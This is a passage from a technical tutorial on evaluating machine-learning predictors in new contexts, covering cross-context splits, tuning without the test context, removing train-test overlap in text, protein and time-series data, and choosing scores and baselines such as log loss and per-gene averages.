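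Hocking and colleagues ran SOAK on 20 datasets, all of them tables or images. One is a table of survey answers about 46,010 American children, with the survey years 2019 and 2020 as contexts. A linear model predicts whether a child has an autism diagnosis. On children from 2020, Same and All were both right 97.59% of the time. Only about 3% of the children have a diagnosis, so always predicting "no diagnosis" would be right about 97% of the time. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.9658 for Same to 0.9670 for All, so combining the years did no harm and may have helped a little.

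Another dataset combines two collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and EMNIST, which differ in how their makers processed the images. On MNIST digits, a convolutional neural network had an error of 1.2% after training on MNIST and 7.0% after training on EMNIST. But training on both collections gave a lower error on MNIST than training on MNIST alone (p = 0.017). Adding data from another context can therefore help even when that data is a poor substitute for local data.

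For sequences, all the windows from one recording should get the same fold number. Otherwise, the Same model trains on close neighbours of its test windows, while the Other model never does. This makes the Same model's error too low, so the difference between the two models exaggerates the effect of the context. If the claim is about new people, all the recordings of one person should also get the same fold number. The SOAK software allows this grouping through a "group" label, separate from the context label.

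The vowel recordings among the 20 datasets illustrate the risk. Their official training and test sets come from different speakers, and a linear model trained on one set did badly on the other. But if the folds divided each speaker's recordings, the same model was trained and tested on the same speakers, so familiar voices could explain some of the difference in its results.

### Matching the sizes of the training sets

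In the digit experiment, the All model also had twice as much training data as the Same model. Training set sizes differ in the autism survey too. With ten folds and 2020 as the test year, the Same model trains on about 25,000 children, the Other model on about 16,400 and the All model on about 41,400. If Other does worse than Same, the cause could be the difference in year or the smaller sample.

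Hocking's slides from 2024 include runs with reduced training sets to check this. The number of training examples affected the error on children from 2020, but not on those from 2019. The 2026 paper leaves a fuller investigation to future work. For sequences, a matched comparison could go as follows:

1. Count the independent units in each training set. These are usually recordings or people, and never overlapping windows.
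2. Take the smallest count, $n$.
3. Draw $n$ whole units at random from each of the larger training sets, keeping the proportions of contexts and classes roughly as they were.
4. Train and score the models.
5. Repeat with several draws, since a small sample can be lucky.

The full-size results are also worth reporting because they show what a user would get from all the available data, while the matched results isolate the effect of where the data came from. Leave-one-context-out needs the same check, because holding out the largest context leaves the smallest training set. In the CLAUDETTE study, 118 contracts remained for training when health was the test sector and 134 when travel was.

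Datasets of the same size can differ in variety. For example, a thousand recordings from eight hospitals vary more than a thousand from one. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies variety on its own by increasing the number of training contexts while keeping the total training budget fixed.

The Same model also needs data from the test context, which has to be planned for when the splits are made. WILDS treats training such models on as much data as the standard ones as the ideal, but none of its ten datasets had enough data from the test context. Where possible, it instead replaced part of the usual training set with data from the test contexts, keeping the total about the same, and tested on the remaining data from those contexts. The resulting model has to fit both kinds of context, so it may do a little worse than one trained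 only on the test context.

### Choosing settings without the test context

A developer has to choose a learning rate, a length of training and often the type of network. Suppose the developer tries 20 combinations and keeps the one that does best on the held-out hospital. The developer has now used that hospital's data to choose the model, and the winning score is probably too good because the combination won partly by luck on that data.

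Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that published studies often failed to explain how they had made such choices. They argued that a method for generalising to new contexts is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Their test software, DomainBed, compared three rules:

- Pooled validation sets aside part of each training context, combines these parts and picks the settings that do best on them. It assumes that the new context will resemble the old ones.
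- Leave-one-context-out validation repeats the held-out design inside the training data. For each combination of settings, it trains one model without each training context, averages the scores on the contexts left out, and retrains the winner on all of them. It assumes that old and new contexts come from a common distribution of contexts.
- Oracle selection picks the settings that do best on data from the test context. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark a method. They included it as a reference point, limited it to 20 looks at the test context and forbade using that context to decide when to stop training.

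Leave-one-context-out validation takes about three times as many training runs as pooled validation. With four contexts and 20 combinations of settings, pooled validation takes 80 runs in total. Leave-one-context-out validation trains three inner models per combination for each test context, plus one final model per test context, which comes to 244 runs.

On seven image datasets, plain training on the pooled data had an average accuracy of 67.0% with pooled validation, 63.8% with leave-one-context-out validation and 68.9% with oracle selection. None of eight specialised methods beat plain training by more than one point under any of these model-selection rules, a result that attracted attention in 2020. Changing the rule changed the average accuracy of plain training by up to 5.1 points.

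Leave-one-context-out validation does worse in those averages mostly because of Colored MNIST, an artificial set of tinted digits in which the link between colour and label changes from context to context. Plain training scored 52.0% there with pooled validation and 34.2% with leave-one-context-out validation. Without that dataset, pooled validation, which takes less compute, is only slightly ahead, averaging 69.5% against 68.7%.

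More recent work has not found a clear advantage for the more compute-intensive rule either. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, developed a selection rule on two image benchmarks, fixed it, and then tested it on two others with 14 test contexts between them. The rule kept the 16 of 64 combinations with the best pooled validation scores, then chose the one with the highest average score across left-out training contexts, after subtracting the standard deviation to penalise uneven performance. Compared with pooled validation alone, accuracy rose by 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. Accuracy rose in five test contexts and fell in nine, even though all 14 choices had improved on the measure the rule was designed to maximise.

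An earlier experiment in the same paper used 8,000 product reviews in four categories. A rule that combined the average and the worst score across left-out categories lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.65, and needed three times as many fits per combination. One possible reason is that each inner model learns from two categories while the final model learns from three, so the best settings for one may not suit the other. Zaveri does not distinguish this from other explanations, such as noisy scores or a new category that differs from the old ones in an unfamiliar way. Each model was also trained for only 200 updates.

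Tuning on the test context still raises scores, so it remains tempting. On HAROOD's sensor data, oracle selection scored nearly two points higher than pooled validation, a gap similar to DomainBed's. A better rule that doesn't use the test context might close some of that gap, but some of it is luck. The practice continues. *PEER pressure* (2025), which proposes a method for learning from a single context, reports tuning its settings on the test data, as earlier work did, but it also gives results with validation sets made from the training context.

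Another option, if contexts are plentiful, is to reserve one only for choosing settings. The WILDS satellite task does this with the years 2013 to 2015, which fall between its training and test periods. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that the organisers of VisDA, a challenge in which models learn from synthetic images and must then recognise real objects, released a labelled dataset for the same purpose, different from both the training and the test data. However, settings that suit the reserved context may not suit the next one.

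*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) used pooled validation but expressed doubt that it was the best rule. That still seems reasonable, because pooled validation takes little computation and doesn't use the test context, and the evidence shows no reliable gain from more elaborate rules, although most of it comes from images. With sequences, the validation set must consist of whole recordings, for the same reason as the folds in SOAK. Researchers should write down their chosen rule before scoring any model on the test context.

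### Graded difficulty: six splits of one planning dataset

Several splits of the same data, each holding out more than the last, can show where performance drops, while a single held-out axis tests only one degree of novelty. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy et al., 2026) uses a series of splits like this to test a system that predicts the result of an action. The system takes a description of the current state, such as which block is on top of which, and an action, such as picking up block C. A frozen language model turns both into vectors, and a small trained network uses them to predict the vector of the next state. The system then ranks 128 candidate states by how close they are to the prediction.

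The data cover nine planning domains, including stacking blocks, ferrying cars and delivering packages. Each domain has several problems with their own objects and goals. The score is the percentage of cases in which the true next state ranks among the top five, and guessing would score 3.9%.

| Split | Training data | Test data | True state in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 80% of the transitions in a domain | The other 20% | 99.7% |
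| Plan-Variant | Some of the best plans for each problem | Other best plans for the same problems | 51.2% |
| Extrapolation | About 80% of the problems in a domain | The remaining problems | 54.6% |
| Multi-Domain | About 80% of the problems in all nine domains, for one shared model | The remaining problems | 37.2% |
| Leave-One-Out | Eight domains | The ninth | 9.2% |
| Cross-Domain | One domain | Another domain | 6.6% |

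The model is almost perfect on Interpolation, which is an ordinary random split. Its score on new delivery problems is likely to be closer to the 54.6% for Extrapolation, and its score on a new kind of puzzle is likely to be little better than guessing. Training on eight domains instead of one raised the score on a new domain by only 2.6 points.

The Cross-Domain figure averages the off-diagonal entries of a nine-by-nine transfer matrix, which hides one partial success. A model trained on the ferry domain scored 22.3% on package delivery, probably because both involve moving objects between places. Leave-One-Out could not have shown which training domain was responsible.

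The drops in score between splits are less comparable than they look in the table, because the wrong answers change as well as the contexts. In Interpolation, the wrong answers come from anywhere in the domain, and many are easy to rule out. In Extrapolation, they come from the same problem as the true state, so part of the 45-point drop is due to harder candidates. In Plan-Variant, they are states along alternative best plans, which often differ from the true state by a single fact. That may be why the score is lower than for Extrapolation, even though the problems are familiar. The Extrapolation score also comes from only one or two held-out problems per domain, and scores ranged from 26% to 76% between domains. Drawing the wrong answers the same way for every split would have made it much easier to tell how much of each drop came from the new context.

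## Removing overlap between training and test contexts

Two contexts with different names can contain the same sequences, close relatives of them, or traces of the same events. A model trained on one and tested on the other then has an advantage it won't have in a really new context. Evaluators therefore have to check the data rather than rely on the names, and each kind of sequence needs different checks.

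### How separate contexts come to share data

The simplest cause of overlap is that datasets share entries. Researchers who predict how fast enzymes work often test on two collections of measurements, DLKcat and Shen. Both draw on the same public databases, and Alwer and Fleming (2025) found in *KinForm* that almost all of DLKcat is also in Shen. A model trained on DLKcat and tested on Shen would already have seen nearly half of the test data.

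Copies of a dataset often differ in name or scale. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the same electricity readings through three public collections, where they are named "Electricity" in two and "ECL" in the third. Another dataset is part of a larger Australian one, with every value divided by 1,000. Conversely, different datasets can look like copies. Two collections include car-ride data from the same year and cite the same source, but one contains Uber rides and the other Lyft rides.

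Sequences can also be related without anyone copying them. Proteins in two species often descend from the same ancestral protein and still share most of their amino acids. Two sets of prompts may come from the same template, which is why Fomin merged two datasets before holding any out. A patient who moves between hospitals leaves heart recordings at both, so holding out the second hospital still leaves a patient from the training data in the test set. Stock indices in Frankfurt and New York fell together in early 2020, so a model trained on one of them through the crash has learned something about the other.

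A test set can contain new measurements of mutations that were already in the training set. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025), in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, used four datasets from 2012 to 2015 that measure how nearly the same set of mutations affects one bacterial enzyme. Models trained on one dataset predicted the others with a correlation of about 0.6. This is useful evidence that the models can predict the results of a new experiment, but little evidence about mutations that nobody has measured.

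### Exact matches and shared fragments

Exact matching is the first step because it takes little computation. Every sequence is converted to a standard form, and any that appear in both the training and test sets are flagged. For text, conversion means removing differences in spacing, capitals and markup. Patients can be matched by identity number or, if the hospitals have removed those, by details such as birth year, sex and dates of stay. Sensor readings need common units. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared rainfall records that one archive stored in tenths of a millimetre and another in hundredths of an inch. After conversion, 299 of 300 records matched day by day.

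A check for identical sequences misses pairs that differ by a single letter. *LEMON-ZEST* (2026) presents a protein model and compares its 726,922 fine-tuning sequences with its test sets. There were no exact matches, but about 10% of the test sequences shared at least 70% of their letters with a training sequence, and about 2.5% shared at least 90%. The paper attributes this to the natural redundancy of proteins and concludes that its scores reflect generalisation. Scoring these similar test sequences separately would test that conclusion more directly.

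For edited text, the usual check compares short runs of words. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of eight-word runs in two documents, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

A 100-word passage has 93 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters eight of them, so the two versions share 85 of 101 distinct runs and $J$ is 0.84. MinHash avoids comparing every pair of documents in full. It turns each run into a number with a hash function and keeps the smallest number for each document. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability $J$, so the fraction of matches across a few hundred hash functions gives a good estimate of $J$ from a short list of numbers per document.

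Searching for shared eight-word runs misses translations and thorough paraphrases. It also misses some light edits, because changing every eighth word of a 100-word passage leaves no eight-word run intact, even though 88 words stay the same. Matching shorter runs would catch these edits but would also flag stock phrases. Contracts by unrelated companies share a lot of legal wording that will also appear in new contracts, so deleting every match would make the test less realistic.

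### Similarity clustering for proteins and DNA

Biologists usually measure overlap by sequence identity, the percentage of positions that have the same letter when two sequences are aligned. They group sequences whose identity is above a chosen threshold and put each group entirely in the training set or the test set. CD-HIT and MMseqs2, two standard programs for this, save time by skipping most comparisons, so they may put similar sequences in different groups.

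Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, propose a stricter procedure:

1. Link every pair of sequences whose identity exceeds the threshold. An approximate search finds most of these pairs without comparing all of them.
2. Treat each set of linked sequences as a family. If chains of resemblance join most of the data into one huge family, divide it into densely linked communities.
3. Assign whole families or communities to training or testing.
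4. Delete any training sequence that still has a link to a test sequence.

Lavertu and colleagues tried it on 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids), predicting how much of each peptide it takes to stop *E. coli* from growing. A frozen protein language model turned each peptide into a vector, and a linear model and a larger neural network then made predictions from the vectors. They repeated everything with ten random seeds and used training sets of the same size for all three kinds of split. The scores are correlations between predicted and measured values.

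| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| MMseqs2, 50% identity | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd, 50% identity | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's lead disappears under the strict split, where the linear model's small lead is well within the variation between seeds. A developer relying on a random split could therefore have chosen the neural network and gained nothing on new families. However, leakage may not explain the neural network's whole advantage. In one random split, Lavertu and colleagues separately scored the 231 test peptides with no training neighbour above 50% identity, and the neural network still led by 0.498 to 0.448. On the 1,494 peptides with a neighbour of at least 80% identity, it led by 0.729 to 0.631.

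Clustering also misses short shared patterns. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PepBenchmark*, note that two peptides can share a short run of amino acids common among active peptides and still have low overall identity. They use a statistical test to find runs that are much more common in one class, then group the peptides that share one. Low identity doesn't guarantee a different function either, since even unrelated proteins can catalyse the same reaction, as Babjac and Hoarfrost (2026) note in *GRIMM*. For each enzyme function, they kept each cluster of 50% identity on one side of the split. A model scored an F1 of 0.859 on new clusters with familiar functions and 0.570 on an outside collection of 392 enzymes. The outside collection also has a different mix of functions, but Babjac and Hoarfrost suggest that 50% clusters may still be too alike for a demanding test.

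When every sequence is a variant of one protein, clustering by overall identity doesn't help. Two variants with one mutation each differ in at most two positions, so any reasonable threshold puts them in the same cluster. The split has to separate the mutated positions instead. Spinner and colleagues did this with 213 datasets on the effects of mutations, using linear models with two kinds of input: the output of a pretrained protein language model, and a one-hot encoding, which records only which amino acid is at each position.

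With random splits, the one-hot encoding often beat the pretrained model. When the test mutations were at positions that never mutated in training, the one-hot encoding's correlation with the measurements fell to about zero, because a linear model can't learn the effects of mutations at a position that never varies in its training data. One-hot encoding is therefore an easy way to check such a split. A high score means that a model can do well on the test by using what it learned about positions that varied in training. *NABench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar split for DNA and RNA, cutting the original sequence into five blocks and testing on mutations in one block at a time.

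The choice of split can also change which model scores best. KinForm comes in two versions that predict an enzyme's turnover number, the number of molecules it can convert per second. KinForm-H describes each protein with 6,912 numbers from pretrained models. KinForm-L compresses them to 600 and repeats unusual proteins in the training data. KinForm-H scored best on both the DLKcat and Shen datasets with random folds, but KinForm-L scored best on both when no protein could appear in both the training and test data, though the differences on Shen were then small and varied between folds.

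Even that stricter split removes only identical proteins, so a mutant that differs from a training protein by one amino acid can stay in the test set. On the proteins least like the training data, KinForm-L's $R^2$ was at most about 0.2, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Alwer and Fleming chose some of their settings on DLKcat. Shen contains nearly all of DLKcat, so it is less independent than they imply when they describe it as the less biased test.

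Overlap doesn't always raise scores. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) describes extra training that teaches protein models to recognise recurring parts of proteins. Results were largely unchanged when this training excluded every protein more than 30% similar to a test protein. This may be because the extra training used different labels from the tests. Training a model with and without the overlapping data, as this study did, measures the effect of overlap much better than counting matches does.

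### Purging and embargo

Data ordered in time need a gap around the test period. Suppose a model predicts total electricity demand over the next seven days from the last 30 days, and the test examples are dated day 100 to day 130. Their outcomes cover days 101 to 137. A training example dated day 96 has an outcome covering days 97 to 103, so it shares three days with the test outcomes.

Purging removes every training example whose outcome period overlaps a test outcome, here the examples from days 94 to 99 and 131 to 136. An embargo removes a further stretch after the test period, here days 137 to 166, to exclude every later training example whose inputs include test days. If all the training data come before the test period, only days 94 to 99 need to be removed. Both terms come from finance, where price series are often short and losing 42 days of examples can harm training.

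A fixed gap between training and test data does not remove correlations that last longer than the gap. It also fails if the evaluator applies it only to the series under test, because other series can carry information about the same days. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which two models forecast metro ridership without training on any metro data. The model whose bus, train and road data ended before the metro test period had a mean absolute error of 439, compared with 248 for the model whose data continued through it.

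Those series were all closely related, so Meyer and colleagues ran a harder test. They trained small models on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and asked them to forecast the S&P 500 in 2020. Extending the training data for the seven indices from December 2019 to the end of 2020 reduced the average error in the crash period (up to 1 May) from 217 to 190, but hardly changed it for the rest of the year. Eight of ten runs improved in the crash period, but scores varied so much between runs that the size of the effect is uncertain. The safest rule is to end all training series at the same cut-off date and test only on later observations.

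### Pretrained predictors with unknown training data

These checks require access to the training data, which users of pretrained models often lack. Time-series foundation models, for example, are trained once on a huge collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the published descriptions of 22 such models and found that only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any of them. They distinguish direct leakage, where the training data includes the test series, from indirect leakage, where it includes a correlated series from the same period.

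The evidence on how much overlap matters is mixed. Meyer and colleagues reanalyse a comparison of two versions of a model called Moirai, one of which had trained on some of the test data. That version's average percentage error was 4 points lower at the small model size and 34 points lower at the large size. These averages are rough because the published table repeats six pairs of scores under two dataset names. The two versions were also trained on different collections of data, so leakage may not be the only cause.

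Yang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in Chronos, another such model. Its training files include some American rain gauges but not others nearby, so the study could compare the two groups over the same years. Four sizes of Chronos did slightly worse on the familiar gauges, but so did five models whose published training lists don't include these gauges, which suggests that the familiar gauges are harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that familiarity lowered the log loss by less than 5.2%, or less than 5.7% if nearby gauges are treated as related. These limits depend on the assumptions of the adjustment, and the study could reliably detect only an advantage of 11.5% or more.

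Yang and colleagues then added copies of rainfall records to the training data and continued training. A benefit became detectable after 8 to 80 exposures to an exact copy, depending on the model. They estimate that Chronos had originally seen each day of its rain-gauge records only about once. TimesFM also learned from near-copies and from blends of a test series with other series, so removing exact copies isn't enough for that model. Small Moirai showed no benefit after 320 exposures. They could not train the large version stably, so this result need not contradict the earlier comparison, in which the small version gained little.

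Without access to the training data, a suspiciously low error is weak evidence that a model has seen the test data. *TSFMAudit* (2026) points out that many series have smooth trends or strong seasons and are easy to predict without prior exposure. Testing on new data is safer. For *It's TIME*, Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) assembled 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. Using them makes direct leakage less likely, but a new series can still cover the same months as related training data. Meyer and colleagues therefore want test data that are both new and later than the training data of every model in the comparison.

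However, scores on later data can also differ for reasons other than leakage. One Chronos model's log loss was about 8% lower on rainfall from June 2024 onwards than on older records from the same group of stations, none of which were in its training data. A difference between old and new scores is therefore a poor measure of leakage, though later data are still the right test for a model that will forecast the future.

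Overlap is a less clear-cut problem when the model was pretrained on unlabelled sequences. Li and colleagues argue that a test of predicted mutation effects remains valid if the model was pretrained on the test sequences but never on the experimental results. That is reasonable if the claim is only that the model can predict new measurements. To show that it generalises to new sequences, the test sequences must be absent from pretraining too.

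### When filtering goes too far

A test can also be stricter than any real use. Zhang and colleagues put every peptide with one of the telltale runs into the training set, so the test peptides contain none. But chemists may have included those runs because they make a peptide active. If future candidates will contain them too, recognising them is part of the task. Similarly, about 81% of the protein shapes in one of *LEMON-ZEST*'s tests also occur in its training data. That test measures whether a predictor can recognise distant relatives with known shapes, so removing the shared shapes would defeat its purpose.

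Strict filtering also leaves less training data. Babjac and Hoarfrost compared a model trained on their filtered data with the same kind of model trained on a larger, less filtered set. The first model did better on the outside collection of 392 enzymes (0.570 against 0.499) but worse on another collection of 149 (0.323 against 0.452).

To match the threshold to the intended use, Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of the sequences that users will submit, measuring each one's distance to its nearest training sequence, and choosing a threshold that gives the test set a similar spread of distances. A laboratory that designs peptides by making small changes to known ones will mostly submit close relatives of the training data. For that laboratory, the neural network's 0.729 on close relatives is a better guide than its 0.505 under the strict split, and the neural network is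 probably the better choice.

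## Scoring predictions and choosing baselines

A predictor may do poorly in a new context because it learned the wrong patterns or because the context is hard to predict. To tell which, evaluators need a score that uses the predicted probabilities, and they need to score several other predictors on the same test data.

### Log loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Let $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ be the probability that a model gives to the symbol $y_t$ after reading the symbols before it. Over a sequence of $n$ symbols, the log loss in bits is

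$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

A model that gives probability 1/2 to the symbol that comes next has a loss of 1 bit, and at probability 1/8 the loss is 3 bits. The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, so overconfidence and underconfidence both increase it. Training software usually uses natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

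Language researchers often report perplexity, which is $2^L$ when the loss $L$ is in bits. A model with a perplexity of 50 is as uncertain as someone choosing among 50 equally likely words. Each extra bit of loss doubles the perplexity, so averaging perplexities across contexts gives a different result from averaging losses and then converting. For example, losses of 4 and 6 bits average 5 bits, which is a perplexity of 32, but the corresponding perplexities of 16 and 64 average 40.

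A second problem is that language models predict tokens, and each model's tokenizer cuts text into tokens in its own way. Suppose that two models each lose 1,000 bits in total on the same 1,000 bytes of text. One tokenizer makes 250 tokens of the text and the other 200, so the losses per token are 4 and 5 bits and the perplexities are 16 and 32, even though the models predicted the text equally well. Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, a benchmark that scores language models on 585 kinds of text, therefore compare models with different vocabularies by bits per byte:

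$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ell}{B \ln 2},$$

where $\ell$ is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the whole text and $B$ is the length of the text in bytes. Both models in the example score 1.

Bits per byte is still not perfectly fair. A model could produce "raining" as "rain" and "ing" or as "ra", "in" and "ing", and its probability for the word is the sum over all such splits. The formula counts only the split that the tokenizer produces. Bhagia and colleagues cite evidence that this typically changes the result by less than 0.5%. A larger problem arises when the contexts are languages. In the usual encoding, a Chinese character takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so a model's bits per byte on Chinese and on English are not directly comparable. Comparing two models on the same Chinese text avoids this problem.

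The way evaluators divide text into inputs also affects the scores. If they join several documents from one context into a single input, the model can use patterns in the earlier documents to predict the later ones better. Bhagia and colleagues score each document separately and cut long ones into non-overlapping pieces. The opening words of each piece are then hard to predict because the model has no earlier text to use, so a context of short documents will look harder than one of long documents.

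### A worked example with two contexts

Suppose that two contexts each produce a sequence of 0s and 1s. In context A, each symbol repeats the one before it with probability 0.9, and in context B with probability 0.6. The predictor sees only the previous symbol, and has had enough training data to learn the repeat rate exactly. If it learned from A, its loss on new data from A is

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits per symbol.}$$

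On B, it gives the same probabilities but repeats are rarer, so it loses

$$-0.6\log_2 0.9 - 0.4\log_2 0.1 = 1.420.$$

The raw gap is 0.951. However, B is less predictable than A, and even a predictor fitted to B loses 0.971 there. That predictor is the within-context reference, and it divides the gap into two parts:

$$\underbrace{1.420 - 0.469}_{\text{raw gap } 0.951} = \underbrace{0.971 - 0.469}_{\text{B is harder: } 0.502} + \underbrace{1.420 - 0.971}_{\text{excess loss: } 0.449}.$$

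More than half of the raw gap would remain even if the predictor knew B perfectly. Only the 0.449 comes from training the predictor on a different context.

Accuracy does not reveal this problem. Always guessing a repeat is the best strategy in both contexts, so the predictor fitted to A is right 60% of the time on B, as often as the one fitted to B. But the probabilities that the predictor fitted to A assigns on B are worse than giving each symbol a probability of one half, which loses only 1 bit per symbol.

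| Predictor fitted to | Loss on A | Loss on B | Excess on A | Excess on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.469 | 1.420 | 0 | 0.449 |
| B | 0.795 | 0.971 | 0.326 | 0 |
| An equal pool of A and B | 0.574 | 1.049 | 0.105 | 0.078 |

Moving from A to B costs more than moving from B to A. The predictor fitted to A is confident, and pays 3.32 bits each time a symbol on B fails to repeat, which happens 40% of the time. The predictor fitted to B is merely too cautious on A. Its raw gap is about −0.18, so it seems to do better in the new context than at home, even though its excess loss is 0.326. In general, with $P$ for the true probabilities in the new context and $p$ for the predicted ones, the excess over a perfect reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

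$$D(P \,\|\, p) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{p(y)},$$

averaged over the inputs that occur in the new context. Swapping $P$ and $p$ generally gives a different number.

Suppose each symbol in a binary sequence repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 in context A and 0.6 in context B. A predictor fitted to an equal pool of the two learns a repeat rate of 0.75. On a random split of the pool, its average log loss is 0.811 bits per symbol, which beats the 1 bit lost by a baseline that gives each symbol probability 0.5. But the predictor loses 0.574 bits on A and 1.049 on B, so it does worse than the baseline on half of the data. In a third context where symbols repeat half the time, it would lose 1.208 bits.

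### Three predictors to compare with

Every cross-context result needs three other scores on the same test data.

A trivial predictor ignores the input. It might assign each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, or always forecast the training average. If a model scores worse than this in a new context, using it there is worse than ignoring the input, as is the case when the predictor fitted to A is tested on B.

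A simple statistical model that uses the input can serve as a baseline. For text, it could be a table of how often each word follows another, and for electricity demand, it could predict the reading from the same hour last week. If a large network can't beat this baseline in new contexts, its extra complexity isn't helping there, even if it does well on a random split.

The within-context reference, such as the Same model in SOAK, learns from the test context's own data and shows what was achievable. With $L_0$ for the trivial predictor's loss and $L_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's, one can place a model's loss $L$ on a common scale:

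$$s = \frac{L_0 - L}{L_0 - L_{\text{ref}}}.$$

A model scores 0 if it matches the trivial predictor and 1 if it matches the reference. With a fair coin as the trivial predictor, the predictor fitted to B scores 0.39 on A. The predictor fitted to A scores about −14 on B, because even the reference beats the coin by only 0.029 bits there. The scale is unstable in contexts where there is little to learn, so the losses should be reported with the scores.

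A reference model trained on only a few local recordings will have a loss well above the lowest achievable, so the excess loss measured against it will be too small or even negative. The reference should at least be the same kind of model as the one under test and be tuned as carefully.

*Meta‐analysis of massively parallel reporter assays enables prediction of regulatory function* (2019) shows how a baseline helps readers interpret cross-context scores. Its models predict how strongly a piece of DNA drives gene activity in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The best model trained on K562 data reached a rank correlation of 0.58 with the measurements, while the best models trained on each of five other datasets reached between 0.21 and 0.44. Without the 0.58, a reader might take 0.44 for a serious failure or for nearly the best possible result. Three of the five datasets came from the same line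 of liver cells, but the models trained on them scored 0.21, 0.30 and 0.44, so experimental design seems to have mattered at least as much as cell type.

### Memorised averages in genomics

The baseline that evaluators can least afford to leave out is often the average of what happened in the training contexts. Schreiber, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *A pitfall for machine learning methods aiming to predict across cell types*, trained neural networks to predict whether a gene is highly active in a particular type of cell. The inputs were the DNA sequence, which is the same in nearly all of a person's cells, and epigenomic measurements, which record chemical marks and other features that differ between cell types. They tested on H1, a line of embryonic stem cells, in three ways:

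| Test | Training data | Test data | Effect of larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-chromosome | H1, some chromosomes | H1, other chromosomes | Almost none |
| Cross-cell-type | 55 other cell lines | H1, at positions seen in training | Steady improvement, up to 100 million parameters |
| Combined | 55 other cell lines, some chromosomes | H1, other chromosomes | No upward trend |

The score was average precision, which summarises the trade-off between false alarms and missed genes across all thresholds. Someone who ran only the cross-cell-type test would have concluded that larger networks generalise better to new cell types. The combined test shows that the improvement depended on having seen the same positions in the genome during training. Schreiber and colleagues found the same pattern when the networks predicted the boundaries of the regions that chromosomes fold into, and when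 they replaced the networks with decision trees.

They then looked for evidence that the networks were memorising which genes are usually active. Networks given only the epigenomic measurements did not improve with size, while those given only the DNA sequence did very well across many cell types, although the sequence contains no information about cell type. Next, they replaced the sequence at each position with random numbers, using the same numbers for that position in every cell type. Larger networks still did better, although the numbers had no biological meaning and could only identify the position. Finally, they predicted each gene's activity in H1 using its average activity in the training cell types, which was more accurate than every network they had trained.

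A little arithmetic explains how memory can look like generalisation. Write the activity of gene $g$ in cell type $c$ as

$$y_{gc} = m_g + d_{gc},$$

where $m_g$ is the gene's average over cell types and $d_{gc}$ is its departure from that average in cell type $c$. If the averages have a variance of 9 and the departures a variance of 1, a model that knows only $m_g$ explains 90% of the variance in a new cell type. It explains none of what makes that cell type different, which is usually the reason for wanting a prediction.

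As Schreiber and colleagues point out, it is legitimate for the networks to memorise each gene's usual activity. This is useful because a biologist who studies a new cell type will be working with the same genome. But a table of averages does this without a network, and did it better. In a public contest to predict where proteins bind to DNA, a similar average outperformed two of the top four entries on the protein CTCF when the test covered positions that the models had trained on. CTCF binds in much the same places in most cell types, which makes the baseline unusually strong. Even the gene activity of a single cell type can predict that of another well. Of the cell types Schreiber and colleagues considered, a kind of immune cell had the gene activity least like that of H1, but it still predicted H1's active genes with an average precision of 0.818.

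Two changes can make the test more informative. The first is to group positions by how much they vary between cell types and score each group separately, which removes most of the benefit of knowing the average. Networks that used only the DNA sequence did markedly worse when scored this way. The second is to have the model predict $d_{gc}$ instead of $y_{gc}$, so that memorising $m_g$ doesn't improve its score. Schreiber and colleagues also suggest giving the model the average as an input. They accept that a model need not beat the average if its purpose is to find unlabelled elements or unusual regions, but they think the comparison is still informative.

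This problem can also arise wherever every context contains the same items. For example, a model that predicts pupils' answers from exam logs can score well at new schools because it has learned which questions are hard.

### Cell models on unseen cell types

More recent models are designed to predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes when an experimenter suppresses one gene or adds a drug. Most of them take a list of activity levels as input rather than a sequence, but the test is the same. Researchers have been unusually thorough in comparing these models with simple baselines.

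Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five pretrained foundation models and two other deep networks. None of the deep models they could test consistently beat the average response in the training data at predicting the effect of suppressing a gene that no training experiment had suppressed. The cell lines in that test were also in the training data, but one result is relevant to new contexts. The most accurate method overall was a linear model that described each suppressed gene by its measured effects in a different cell line.

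*Systema* (2025) also reports that averages did about as well as established models across ten datasets. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) extends the comparison to groups of cells absent from training, using four datasets and four deep models.

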